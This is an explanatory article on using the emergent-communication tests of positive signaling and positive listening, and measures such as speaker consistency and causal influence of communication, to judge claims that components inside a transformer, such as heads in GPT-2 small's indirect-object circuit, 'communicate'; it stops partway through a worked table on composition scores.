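# Positive signaling and positive listening as tests for messages inside neural networks

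## Senders, receivers and the parts of a transformer

Positive signaling and positive listening are two conditions for communication between a sender and a receiver. Signaling is positive if the sender's messages vary with what it observes or does, and listening is positive if changing the message changes what the receiver does. Both terms come from research on emergent communication, in which artificial agents are given a message channel and learn by trial and error what to send over it. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) defined the two conditions in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*. They also trained agents whose messages predicted the sender's next moves but had almost no effect on the other agents' moves.

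Researchers who study the inside of a single network use similar language. They mostly study the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, whose working parts are attention heads and MLP layers. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, write that certain heads "tell the mover head" to attend less to a particular word. The interpretability benchmark *MIB* (2025) says that signals from the same heads "inform other components". Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, asks of a whole model, "Who is talking to whom?"

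A sentence of this kind can rest on very little evidence. A researcher might record a head's output over many texts, notice that it varies with some property of the text, such as whether a name has appeared before, and conclude that the head passes information about that property to later heads. The recordings show that the output and the property are correlated, but not whether a different output would have changed any later head's behavior, and quite possibly nobody has tested that. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, remark that researchers frequently assume that heads communicate by adding specific features to the vectors that later heads take in.

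### The two definitions

Lowe and colleagues wrote their definitions for agents that act over a series of time steps. Let $\bar m$ be the sequence of messages an agent sends, $\bar o$ the sequence of its observations and $\bar a$ the sequence of its actions. The agent exhibits positive signaling if

$$\bar m \not\perp \bar o \quad \text{or} \quad \bar m \not\perp \bar a,$$

where the struck-through symbol stands for statistical dependence: someone who knows the observations (or the actions) can guess the messages better than someone who does not.

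Positive listening concerns the agent at the other end. Let $\pi(o, m)$ be its policy, the rule that turns its own observation $o$ and an incoming message $m$ into behavior. The agent exhibits positive listening if another agent can produce at least one message $m$ for which

$$\lVert \pi(o, \mathbf{0}) - \pi(o, m) \rVert_\tau > 0.$$

Here $\mathbf{0}$ is a message of all zeros, and the double bars denote the distance between the courses of action the policy is expected to follow in the two cases. The test checks whether behavior changes when the message is blanked out and the observation stays the same.

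An observer can test for positive signaling just by watching, but testing for positive listening requires an intervention, because it compares two runs that differ only in the message. Positive signaling doesn't require a receiver. The message doesn't have to be about anything for positive listening to occur, so a receiver that reacts to random noise would pass the test. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, conclude that positive signaling doesn't guarantee communication, since the receiver could ignore even very informative messages.

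*Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates positive listening with three agents that hunt prey on a ten-by-ten grid. One agent finds the prey and broadcasts at step 9. At step 10, a second agent reverses direction and heads for the prey. This agent is designed to be blind, so the message is the obvious cause, but strictly meeting the definition requires rerunning the same episode without the broadcast arriving.

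Lowe and colleagues call the definitions "very loose" and expect most agents that can communicate to satisfy them to some degree. Any dependence, however slight, counts as signaling, and a single message with a tiny effect is enough for listening. They therefore speak of the extent to which an agent signals or listens, and use the two terms mainly to sort metrics. A positive result on either test is not very informative without a measure of its strength.

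### Mutual information

For signaling, the usual number is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a property $X$ and a message $M$ it is

$$I(X; M) = \sum_{x, m} p(x, m) \log_2 \frac{p(x, m)}{p(x)\,p(m)}.$$

Suppose that a researcher runs a model on 100 sentences. In half of them a certain name is a repeat, in the other half it is new, and the researcher sorts a head's output into "high" and "low":

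| | Output high | Output low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name is a repeat | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Name is new | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

If output and property were independent, every cell would hold about 25. Each of the two cells with 40 contributes $0.4 \times \log_2(0.4/0.25) \approx 0.271$, and each of the two cells with 10 contributes $0.1 \times \log_2(0.1/0.25) \approx -0.132$. The four contributions sum to about 0.28 bits. A head that separated the two kinds of sentence perfectly would score 1 bit, and a head whose output never changed would score 0.

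The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) writes the same quantity as a difference of two entropies, which is often easier to think with. Entropy here is the uncertainty about the message, measured in bits. Before the sentence is known, the message is equally likely to be high or low, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Once the sentence is known, the odds are 80 to 20, which leaves 0.72 bits. The difference is again 0.28 bits.

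This calculation uses no information about a receiver, so the table would be the same even if every later part of the model ignored the head.

### What writes and what reads

Agents and components are different things, but there is a formal bridge between them. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that when one agent network passes a continuous vector to another, the vector is equivalent to one more layer of activations in a single larger network. An analyst can use the equivalence in the other direction: cut one network into an earlier and a later part, and treat the activations that pass between them as the message. (The same survey holds that only discrete symbols make a simulation genuinely "multi-agent", so the equivalence supports borrowing the tests more than it supports calling the parts agents.)

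In a transformer the cut is easy to make because of the way the parts connect. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one running vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model that interpretability researchers use much as biologists use fruit flies, has a stream of 768 numbers per position and 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by an MLP layer. No component overwrites the stream. Each computes something from it and adds the result, so that what a component receives at position $i$ is a plain sum:

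$$x_i = \mathrm{emb}(t_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_{c} \Delta_c(i).$$

The first term is the vector for the token itself, the second is the vector for its place in the text, and $\Delta_c(i)$ is whatever the earlier component $c$ added there. The notation is Wang's. The picture goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which calls the stream a "communication channel" because it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) makes the stronger claim that it is the only channel between components across layers and positions. However, a normalization step rescales the stream before it enters each component. Elhage and colleagues fold that step into the neighboring weights, except for a scaling factor that varies with the input.

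A component "writes" to the stream by adding a vector to it, and "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, which picks out some directions and discards the rest. The sum doesn't specify which component a vector is for, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that any component's output can influence any later component, even one many layers later.

An attention head moves information from one token position to another, and Elhage and colleagues divide its work into two separable jobs. One is where to look. The head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position it may attend to, and the match between query and key fixes the weight $A_{ij}$ that position $i$ places on position $j$. The other is what to copy. A value matrix $W_V$ reads from the attended positions, and an output matrix $W_O$ writes the weighted mixture at the current one:

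$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V x_j.$$

An earlier head can affect a later one through the later head's queries, keys or values. Changing the queries or keys alters where the later head attends, and changing the values alters what it copies.

MLP layers work within a single position. Each consists of neurons, and each neuron has one read direction $r$ and one write direction $w$. The neuron computes $a = r^\top x$, applies a nonlinear function $g$, and adds $g(a)\,w$ to the stream. Neurons are the simplest senders to examine because $w$ is fixed, so the message is a single number, $g(a)$.

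Heads and neurons are the parts the model was built from, but they need not be the best units for analysis. Elhage and colleagues observe that one MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so components have to share directions. Researchers try to separate these shared directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild an activation vector as the sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Each direction is a feature, which researchers hope stands for one property. Wang argues that features can be writers and readers, as heads and neurons can, because the autoencoder's encoder reads from the stream and its decoder writes back to it. However, features reconstruct the activation vector with some error, and the analyst trains the dictionary and adds it to the model.

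The loose definitions become a problem when all parts share one stream. Franco and Crovella inspected heads in GPT-2 small and found that most earlier heads write something into the directions from which a given later head computes its queries or keys. A test for whether anything from head A reaches head B would therefore be positive for the great majority of pairs. Wang distinguishes the channels that the weights permit from what passes through them on actual text, and scores computed from the weights alone can show only which channels are permitted.

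### The running example

The best-known case of heads described as communicating comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the indirect object a higher score than the subject 99.3% of the time.

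The method that suffices for a person is to list the names, strike out the one that occurs twice, and say the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads carry out roughly this procedure, and they sort the heads into seven classes:

| Label | What Wang and colleagues say the heads do |
|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and write its position |
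| Previous-token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first "John"; same role as the duplicate-token heads |
| Inhibition heads | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and write into the mover heads' queries |
| Mover heads | At the final "to", attend to the names and copy the one they attend to |
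| Negative mover heads | Write against the name they attend to |
| Backup mover heads | Take over the copying when an experimenter disables the mover heads |

Merullo and colleagues work with three heads that form a chain: the duplicate-token head 3.0, the inhibition head 7.9 and the mover head 9.9. Inhibition and mover heads were originally called "S-Inhibition" (S for subject) and "Name Mover" heads. The numbers follow the usual convention of layer first, then head, both counted from zero, so head 7.9 is head 9 in layer 7.

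The labels describe different things. "Mover" describes a head's effect on the model's output and involves no later head. Wang and colleagues support this label by showing that the three main mover heads, when given a name, put it among their top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. "Duplicate-token" describes what the head detects. That name implies signaling at most, but the heads are also said to "signal that token duplication has occurred", which suggests a receiver.

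"Inhibition" is the only one of these labels that implies listening, because it means reducing the mover heads' attention to "John". "Interpretability in the Wild" tested this by replacing the inhibition heads' output with output from a sentence about three unrelated names, only along the route into the mover heads' queries. The mover heads' attention shifted back toward the first "John". Merullo and colleagues got a compatible result by deleting single components of the inhibition heads' weights, which in most cases cut the mover head's preference for "Mary" by 7 to 14%. These interventions test listening, so they support the claim that inhibition heads "tell" mover heads something.

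The duplicate-token heads are a more mixed case. Intervening on their route into the inhibition heads lowers the model's score, which shows that their message matters. Its content is less certain, because Wang and colleagues say they lacked time for some checks, including whether these heads' weights copy information about position. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) later examined features in the layers that hold the induction heads and found that the supposed position signal records whether the repeated name comes after the word "and".

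Labels also change meaning when they are used outside the paper that coined them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a description of the circuit by the language model GPT-5 in which the inhibition heads directly suppress the subject's score at the output. This claim leaves out the mover heads, whose response was the only evidence for the label. The meaning of "signal" also varies. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, use the word only for contents of the stream that cause a head to attend to a pair of tokens, so their definition includes a response by the receiver, which positive signaling does not require.

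### The order of work

Before claiming that head 3.0 sends head 7.9 a message that a name is a repeat, a researcher specifies which head sends, which receives, at which token positions, and along which directions of the residual stream, because the results of both tests can depend on these choices. The signaling test comes next, since it needs only recorded activations. The researcher measures how strongly the output of 3.0 depends on whether the name is a repeat. For the listening test, the researcher changes that output on its way to 7.9, holds everything else fixed, and measures what 7.9 does differently.

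The researcher then compares the two results, which can occur in any of four combinations. If both are positive, the researcher still has to check the content, because 7.9 may be responding to something else that 3.0 writes along with the repetition. The researcher chooses the label last, and the evidence may support "affects" or "correlates with" rather than "tells".

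## The experiments that separated signaling from listening

Lowe and colleagues wanted to know whether researchers could trust the usual measures of communication between agents. They used matrix games, which are small enough to make the agents' behavior easy to inspect. In a matrix game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents each pick an action at the same time, and a table gives each agent's payoff for every pair of actions. Lowe and colleagues added a message channel. A coin flip decides which agent sends a single symbol first. The other agent sees it and sends one back, and then both act. Messages can affect the payoffs only by changing how an agent acts.

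Each agent saw both payoff tables and both messages but remembered nothing from earlier rounds. The tables had 2, 4 or 8 actions per player, and the channel had 4, 6 or 10 symbols respectively, so every action could have its own symbol. Each player had its own payoffs, so the agents' interests only partly overlapped.

The agents are small neural networks. Two shared layers, called the trunk, process the input and pass their result to separate linear outputs for the action and the message. A third output estimates the expected reward for use in training. Training applies the same rule to actions and messages, making a choice more likely if it led to more reward than expected.

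The agents never learned to communicate when the payoff table was fixed. Where their interests partly overlapped, they settled on one action and repeated it, so messages about their intentions would have added no information. Lowe and colleagues therefore drew new values for every payoff each round, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 3. This made each agent uncertain about what the other would do, so a message about the sender's intentions could be useful.

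### Three measures from one formula

Speaker consistency (SC) is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action:

$$\mathrm{SC} = I(a_1; m_1).$$

Speaker consistency (SC) measures positive signaling. The probabilities in its formula are shares of games, so $p(a_1, m_1)$ is the share in which agent 1 sent $m_1$ and then took action $a_1$. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced SC and uses a version normalized to run from 0 to 1.

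Instantaneous coordination (IC), from the same paper, replaces the sender's action with the receiver's:

$$\mathrm{IC} = I(a_2; m_1).$$

Its purpose is to measure positive listening, but it can miss listening completely. Lowe and colleagues give an example in which agent 1 always announces truthfully what it will do and agent 2 always plays its best response. With random payoffs and two actions, four kinds of game are equally common:

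| Agent 2's payoffs favor | Reply to "I will take 1" | Reply to "I will take 2" |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 regardless | 1 | 1 |
| Action 2 regardless | 2 | 2 |
| Matching agent 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Doing the opposite | 2 | 1 |

In half of all games, a different message would have changed agent 2's action. But agent 2 takes each action half the time whichever message it receives, so over many games, knowing the message doesn't help predict the action, and IC is zero.

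IC can also be positive when agent 2 isn't listening. If both agents see the same thing and each reacts to it, agent 1's message will correlate with agent 2's action even if agent 2 never looks at the message. Lowe and colleagues count a positive IC as sufficient evidence of listening, but this inference is valid only if nothing both agents can see influences both the message and the action.

The causal influence of communication (CIC) avoids both problems by staying inside one game at a time. The experimenter holds the payoffs fixed, gives the receiver each possible message in turn, and reads off the receiver's action probabilities. For game $t$, with observations $o_1$ and $o_2$,

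$$p_t(a_2, m_1) = \pi_2(a_2 \mid o_2, m_1)\;\pi_1(m_1 \mid o_1),$$

$$\mathrm{CIC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{a_2}\sum_{m_1} p_t(a_2, m_1)\,\log\frac{p_t(a_2, m_1)}{p_t(a_2)\,p_t(m_1)}.$$

Like IC, CIC measures mutual information, but it gets its probabilities from an intervention within each game, whereas IC gets them by counting what happened across games. In the example above, CIC would detect agent 2's response in the last two kinds of game, provided agent 1 has some chance of sending either message.

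### Messages that predicted the sender's actions

In the two-action games, speaker consistency was 0.202, compared with about 0.001 for random messages. Lowe and colleagues use natural logarithms, so 0.202 is about 0.29 bits, almost the same dependence as in the earlier example of a head whose output matched the repetition of a name 80% of the time.

Other common measures agreed. Context independence (CI), which *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers* (2018) introduced, is high if each concept has a symbol of its own. For every concept $c$ in a set $C$, the analyst finds the message $m^c$ that most strongly predicts it, and then computes

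$$\mathrm{CI} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c} p(m^c \mid c)\;p(c \mid m^c).$$

A sender scores 1 if it uses one dedicated symbol per concept, and lower if it alternates between two synonyms, even though its messages are just as informative. The agents in the two-action games scored 0.408, compared with 0.137 for random messages. Their messages also had lower entropy than random ones, and a plot of the learned policies showed one agent clearly signaling its next action. From these results alone, a researcher could easily have reported that communication had emerged.

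Lowe and colleagues then retrained the agents with a scrambled channel. Each agent still produced a message, but throughout training both agents saw a random symbol in its place. No message could influence anybody, so no agent could gain anything by sending an informative one. Speaker consistency was nevertheless 0.198, practically the same as before:

| Speaker consistency | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
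|---|---|---|---|
| Default training | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Untrained message output | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for action and message | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Scrambling the messages barely affected the agents' rewards either. In the two-action games, they earned an average reward of 1.42 with scrambled messages and 1.43 with real ones, and the differences in the larger games were similarly small.

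The last two rows of the table show where the signal came from. The action output is linear, so it can choose different actions for different payoffs only if the trunk has separated those inputs. When Lowe and colleagues plotted the trunk's last layer, the inputs were grouped by the action the agent then took. The message output is also a linear function of that layer, so even with random weights it is likely to assign different messages to different groups. This is why an untrained message output reached 0.171, and why the figure dropped to 0.028 when each agent had separate networks for actions and messages.

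Lowe and colleagues write that speaker consistency "completely disappears" with separate networks, which is fair for 2 and 8 actions. With 4 actions, however, it was still 0.124, about a quarter of the default value and far above the 0.008 for random messages. A separate message network still receives the payoffs that determine the action, so some dependence between message and action may arise that way. The shared trunk accounts for most of the speaker consistency, but perhaps not all of it.

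The pattern also held when the agents played repeated games, remembered the last five rounds and learned with a different algorithm. In this setup, speaker consistency in the two-action games was 0.169 by default, 0.195 with scrambling and 0.016 with separate networks. The signal in these agents was a by-product of learning to act. Lowe and colleagues conjecture that the same thing could happen wherever action and message outputs share layers, though they don't claim that it happens often.

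### Almost no influence, and a minimum that should be zero

The scrambled runs prove that signaling can arise where listening is impossible. They leave open whether the agents with a working channel listened to each other, and Lowe and colleagues used CIC to find out. They compared the scores from 1,000 test games with a minimum, which they describe as the value CIC takes when changing the message has no effect on the receiver's action probabilities:

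| | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of symbols | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Reported minimum CIC | 1.386 | 1.792 | 2.303 |
| Reported average CIC | 1.408 | 1.797 | 2.303 |
| Games within 2% of the minimum | 89.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |

Lowe and colleagues conclude that in the vast majority of games the message had no effect on the other agent's action.

The reported minima are odd, however, because they equal the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of symbols. CIC is a mutual information, so it should be zero when one quantity has no influence on the other.

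The published algorithm should return 0 for a receiver that ignores the message. Suppose four messages are equally likely and the receiver takes action A with probability 0.7 whichever message arrives. Then $p(A, m) = 0.7 \times 0.25 = 0.175$ for each message. The four values sum to $p(A) = 0.7$, and the ratio inside the logarithm is $0.175 / (0.7 \times 0.25) = 1$. The logarithm of 1 is 0, and the same holds for the other action, so the algorithm gives 0. The reported scores are too high for any receiver, because the mutual information between a message and an action can't exceed the entropy of the action, which with two actions is at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$.

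One programming error would produce exactly these minima. If the code averaged $p(A, m)$ over the four messages instead of summing it, it would use 0.175 in place of 0.7, which would make every ratio four times too large and raise the score by $\ln 4 \approx 1.386$. With six and ten symbols, the same error would add 1.792 and 2.303. This is a guess, because Lowe and colleagues don't explain the offset.

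If the guess is right, the true influence is the amount above the minimum, which averages 0.022, 0.005 and 0.000. The conclusion would still hold, and only the "2%" would need careful interpretation, because it is a percentage of the offset. For two actions, 2% of the offset is 0.028, or 4% of the largest possible influence.

Later versions of the measure do start at zero. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended CIC to many time steps by taking the receiver's history $x_t$ and the same history with all messages removed, $x'_t$:

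$$\mathrm{CIC}(x_t) = H(a_t \mid x'_t) - H(a_t \mid x_t).$$

If messages make no difference, the two entropies are equal and the result is 0. The survey *Emergent Language* gives the same form.

A low average can also hide listening. In about one in nine two-action games, CIC was above the 2% line. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar pattern in agents that earned extra reward when their messages changed what others did. Their influence exceeded its mean in fewer than 10% of time steps, and instantaneous coordination was high only when the analysis was limited to steps with at least average influence. So a researcher who finds a low average needs to check the distribution before concluding that nobody listens.

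### Why the receivers ignored the messages

An agent's message carried information about its next action, but the other agent made little use of it. Lowe and colleagues investigated why by training probes, which are small models, to predict the opponent's action. Some probes used the agent's input and others used the last layer of its trunk. Leaving out the opponent's message didn't significantly reduce the probes' accuracy. The message was redundant because each agent could see its opponent's payoffs and work out from them what the opponent was likely to do. Also, in half of the random two-action games, a given agent has one action that is best whatever the opponent does, so predicting the opponent's action doesn't help it choose.

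Eccles and colleagues describe another possible reason besides redundancy, which can apply even when messages would be useful. If the sender's symbols are close to random, the receiver can often do no better than ignore them, and the sender then has no reason to make them less random. Training methods that encourage exploration by rewarding varied behavior make this worse because they push messages toward randomness.

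Eccles and colleagues tried to get agents out of the trap by rewarding signaling and listening directly. The sender's extra training term favors messages that are varied overall but predictable from the sender's own history. The receiver's term favors action probabilities that differ from what they would be without messages. They warn that most policies that do well on these terms earn little reward in the game, because much of what a sender could report is irrelevant to the task and most ways of reacting to messages are harmful.

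### What each measure can support

Lowe and colleagues sorted the measures by whether a positive result is sufficient for signaling or listening, and whether it is necessary:

| Measure | Sufficient for signaling | Necessary for signaling | Sufficient for listening | Necessary for listening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker consistency | Yes | No | No | No |
| Context independence | Yes | No | No | No |
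| Entropy of messages | No | No | No | No |
| Instantaneous coordination | No | No | Yes | No |
| Message input norm | No | No | No | Yes |
| Reward gain from adding a channel | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Inspecting messages by eye | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| CIC | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Speaker consistency isn't necessary for signaling, because a message may be about something other than the sender's next action, such as an earlier observation. Entropy is of little use on its own, because a sender that always repeats one symbol has very low entropy but conveys nothing.

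The message input norm is the size of the weights that connect messages to the receiver's first layer. If it is zero, messages cannot affect the receiver, so it cannot be listening. A large norm is much weaker evidence that the receiver is listening. In the matrix games, the message weights were about as large as the payoff weights, although the messages had hardly any effect on behavior.

If reward drops when the channel is blanked in a trained agent, that is weak evidence that the messages were useful. Neural networks often fail on inputs unlike those they saw in training, and a message of all zeros may be such an input even if real messages contained nothing useful. The formal definition of positive listening has the same weakness because it also compares a message with all zeros, whereas CIC compares messages that the sender might actually send. Lowe and colleagues recommend training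 agents from scratch with and without a channel, but Lazaridou and Baroni point out that the channel adds capacity, which may help the agents learn even if they never use it to communicate. Scrambled training is a better control for both problems because it removes only the information and keeps the architecture and the range of symbols the same.

*When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how the presence of messages can matter when their content does not. Language models played matrix games and exchanged lists of ten numbers. In one condition, the experimenters replaced the models' numbers with random ones. For two cooperative agents, both running Mistral Large, this cut cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 0.95 in the other conditions to 0.59. But the experimenters found no significant dependence of a player's action on which random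 numbers it received in any of the 53 combinations they could test. If they had compared only "message" with "no message", they would have counted this as listening.

When the models wrote the numbers themselves, the same test was positive in 21 of 60 combinations, where chance would give about 3. Payoffs were constant within each combination, so the test avoided the averaging problem that undermines instantaneous coordination. But the test is still observational, and the second player writes its message after seeing the first player's. The second player's message could therefore correlate with the first player's action only because both are related to the first player's message. The test could also be positive without any intent to send a message, as it was in 23 of 57 combinations when the models were told only to output random numbers.

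If agents earn more reward when a communication channel is added, that is good evidence that they use it, particularly in games where they can only send and receive signals. But agents can sometimes earn the same reward without messages by learning a convention, so they may be communicating even if adding the channel doesn't raise their reward. Comparing two algorithms by reward is even less reliable, because the one that earns more may have learned to act better rather than to communicate better.

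Researchers still use this measure. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* measures listening by the reward gain when communication is enabled. It also uses the name "speaker consistency" for a different quantity, the cosine similarity of messages that accompany the same type of event. A sender that always transmits the same vector would get a perfect score on this version and zero on the original, so anyone who cites a speaker consistency score should check which formula produced it.

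### How many messages make a difference

The definition of positive listening requires only one message that changes behavior. Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, proposed a stricter version. A receiver listens with sensitivity $s$ if the message it got leads to a different action than at least $s$ of the other possible messages would have:

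$$\pi(o, m) \neq \pi(o, m') \quad \text{for at least } s \text{ different } m'.$$

In a channel with four symbols, one of which stands for silence, a receiver that reacts to any message but treats the three real symbols alike has a sensitivity of 1 when one of them arrives. A receiver that responds differently to every symbol has a sensitivity of 3. Cope and Schoots let $s$ run up to the total number of symbols, but it can't reach that maximum because a message can't produce a different action from itself. Sensitivity counts the messages that would change the receiver's action but doesn't measure how much they would change it, so it complements CIC.

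Lazaridou and Baroni make the strongest claim for CIC, writing that only a high value is both necessary and sufficient for positive listening, "and thus communication". But positive listening doesn't establish communication, because a receiver can react strongly to random symbols, and Lowe and colleagues don't treat CIC as evidence of signaling in their own table. Positive listening also doesn't require a high CIC, since a tiny effect is enough.

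CIC also weights each message by the probability that the sender would send it in that game, which causes a problem when the sender is predictable. If agent 1 chooses its action deterministically from the payoffs and announces it truthfully, it sends one symbol with probability 1 in any given game. All other symbols have weight 0, so CIC is 0, even if agent 2 would have acted differently on each of them. This is the example that Lowe and colleagues used against instantaneous coordination, with the sender made deterministic. Their trained senders retained some randomness, with an average message entropy of 1.116 in the two-action games out of a possible 1.386, so their low scores probably reflect receivers that ignored the messages. With a more predictable sender, the experimenter can give every message equal weight instead. An attention head is a deterministic sender, since the same text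 always produces the same output, so CIC needs an adjustment of this kind before it can measure anything between components.

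## Choosing the sender, the channel and the receiver

In the matrix games, the experimenters knew which symbol was the message because they had built the channel. A transformer has no labeled channel, so a researcher has to specify the sending and receiving components, their token positions, the vector that counts as the message, and the change in the receiver that counts as a response.

The message should be what the sender adds to the residual stream, not the whole stream at the sender's position. When head 7.9 of GPT-2 small reads the stream at the second "John", its input is the sum of 93 vectors: two embeddings and the outputs of 84 heads and 7 MLP layers. If a probe detects from this sum that the name is a repeat, head 3.0 is only one of many possible sources of that information.

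*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) deals with this problem for five heads whose outputs depend on token position. The position embedding has already added position to the stream, so the heads might only be amplifying it. The experimenters removed the positional part of the five heads' outputs but kept the embedding's contribution. The model's loss, which measures its prediction error, rose by 0.0117 nats, 38 times as much as in the controls. Something later in the model must therefore use what these heads add, although the experiment doesn't identify what it is.

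Two of the five heads also write position into largely the same directions. Their overlap is 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, where random subspaces of that size would score 0.004. Finding a positional signal in those directions therefore doesn't show which of the two heads wrote it.

### A head, a neuron and a feature

One example is the claim that head 3.0 signals to head 7.9 that a name is a repeat. The message is the vector that 3.0 adds at the second "John". Head 7.9 copies information from that position to the final "to", so the most direct response to measure is a change in what 7.9 writes at "to".

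A researcher could instead measure where 7.9 attends, or whether the model still answers "Mary", but those measurements support different claims. If an experimenter alters 3.0's output for all later components, the answer may change through components other than 7.9. The answer may also stay the same even though 7.9 responded, because a later component compensated.

With an MLP neuron there is less to choose, because its message is just the number $g(a)$ times a fixed write direction $w$. Suppose the receiver is a later neuron with read direction $r'$. Leaving normalization aside, the sender changes the receiver's input by

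$$g(a)\; r'^\top w.$$

If $r'$ and $w$ are unit vectors with a cosine of 0.5 and $g(a)$ is 2, the receiver's input rises by 1. A rise from 0 to 1 clearly changes the receiver's output, but a rise from −5 to −4 barely changes it, because GPT-2's nonlinear function turns strongly negative inputs into values near zero. The response to record is therefore the receiving neuron's output rather than its input.

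Many newer models have gated MLPs, in which each neuron has two read directions. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) lists "gate" and "up" as the matrices that read from the stream and "down" as the one that writes to it. For such a neuron, the specification should include the read direction through which the message is supposed to enter.

Features need the most care because a feature may have no single sender. If an analyst trains a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream, a feature's activation can combine contributions from many components, so the analyst has to work out how much comes from the component in question. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) does this for head 4.11, a previous-token head. At the word "went", the head contributes to one feature for words that follow a particular name, such as "John", and to another for words that follow any name.

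The same work edited the components through which 4.11 operates and found that 4.11 attended much less to the previous token at many positions. This is evidence about what determines where 4.11 attends. Testing whether an induction head uses the "follows John" feature instead requires changing that part of 4.11's write, at that position, and measuring where the induction head attends.

### Three routes into an attention head

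If the receiver is an attention head, the researcher also has to choose a route. A head scores each pair of positions by taking the dot product of a query and a key and dividing it by the square root of the head's width. A softmax then turns each position's scores into attention weights that sum to 1 (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

To see where a sender can enter, split the stream at position $i$ into the sender's write $\Delta_i$ and everything else, $\bar x_i$. Let $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ combine the receiver's query and key matrices. Again leaving normalization aside, the score $s_{ij}$ that position $i$ gives position $j$ splits into four terms, as Wang derives:

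$$\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\; s_{ij} = \bar x_i^\top W_{QK}\, \bar x_j + \bar x_i^\top W_{QK}\, \Delta_j + \Delta_i^\top W_{QK}\, \bar x_j + \Delta_i^\top W_{QK}\, \Delta_j.$$

The first term doesn't involve the sender. In the second, the sender affects the key at the attended position, and in the third it affects the query at the attending position. The last term covers senders that affect both the key and the query. Wang proves that the normalized strength of this combined route can't exceed that of either the query route or the key route alone. In GPT-2 small it is at most 0.35 times the weaker of the two, so Wang leaves it out of the map.

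The value route doesn't appear in the score at all. The sender's write at position $j$ passes through the receiver's value and output matrices, and the receiver adds $A_{ij} W_O W_V \Delta_j$ at position $i$. The three routes involve different positions and different responses, as the running example shows:

| Route | Example | Where the sender writes | Response to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Inhibition head 7.9 to mover head 9.9 | Final "to" | Where 9.9 attends from "to" |
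| Key | Previous-token head 4.11 to induction head 5.5 | Token after the first "John" | Whether 5.5 attends there from the second "John" |
| Value | Duplicate-token head 3.0 to inhibition head 7.9 | Second "John" | What 7.9 writes at "to" |

A researcher who looks only at head 7.9's attention pattern could therefore miss its response to head 3.0 completely. For queries and keys, a change in the attention scores isn't enough to establish a response. If the sender raises all of a query position's scores by the same amount, the softmax returns the same weights.

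When one head copies what another has copied, the two are connected through values and act like a single unit, which Elhage and colleagues call a "virtual attention head". Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its effect on content is the product of their value and output matrices. A pair connected through queries or keys doesn't reduce to a single head in this way.

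### The composition score

Elhage and colleagues proposed a number for how strongly the weights connect two heads. It requires no text, because it uses only the matrix through which the sender writes and the one through which the receiver reads. For sender $s$ and receiver $r$, the key version is

$$C_K = \frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{\,r}\, W_{OV}^{\,s} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{\,r} \rVert_F\; \lVert W_{OV}^{\,s} \rVert_F},$$

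where $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, and the subscript $F$ marks the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The query version uses the transpose of $W_{QK}^{\,r}$, and the value version uses $W_{OV}^{\,r}$ in its place.

Imagine a stream with only four dimensions. The sender writes along the first dimension with a strength of 2 and along the second with a strength of 1, so its norm is $\sqrt{2^2 + 1^2} = \sqrt 5$. The receiver reads only one dimension, with a strength of 3:

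| Dimension the receiver reads | Norm of the product | Score $C$ | $C^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | $6/(3\sqrt5) \approx 0.89$ | 0.8 |
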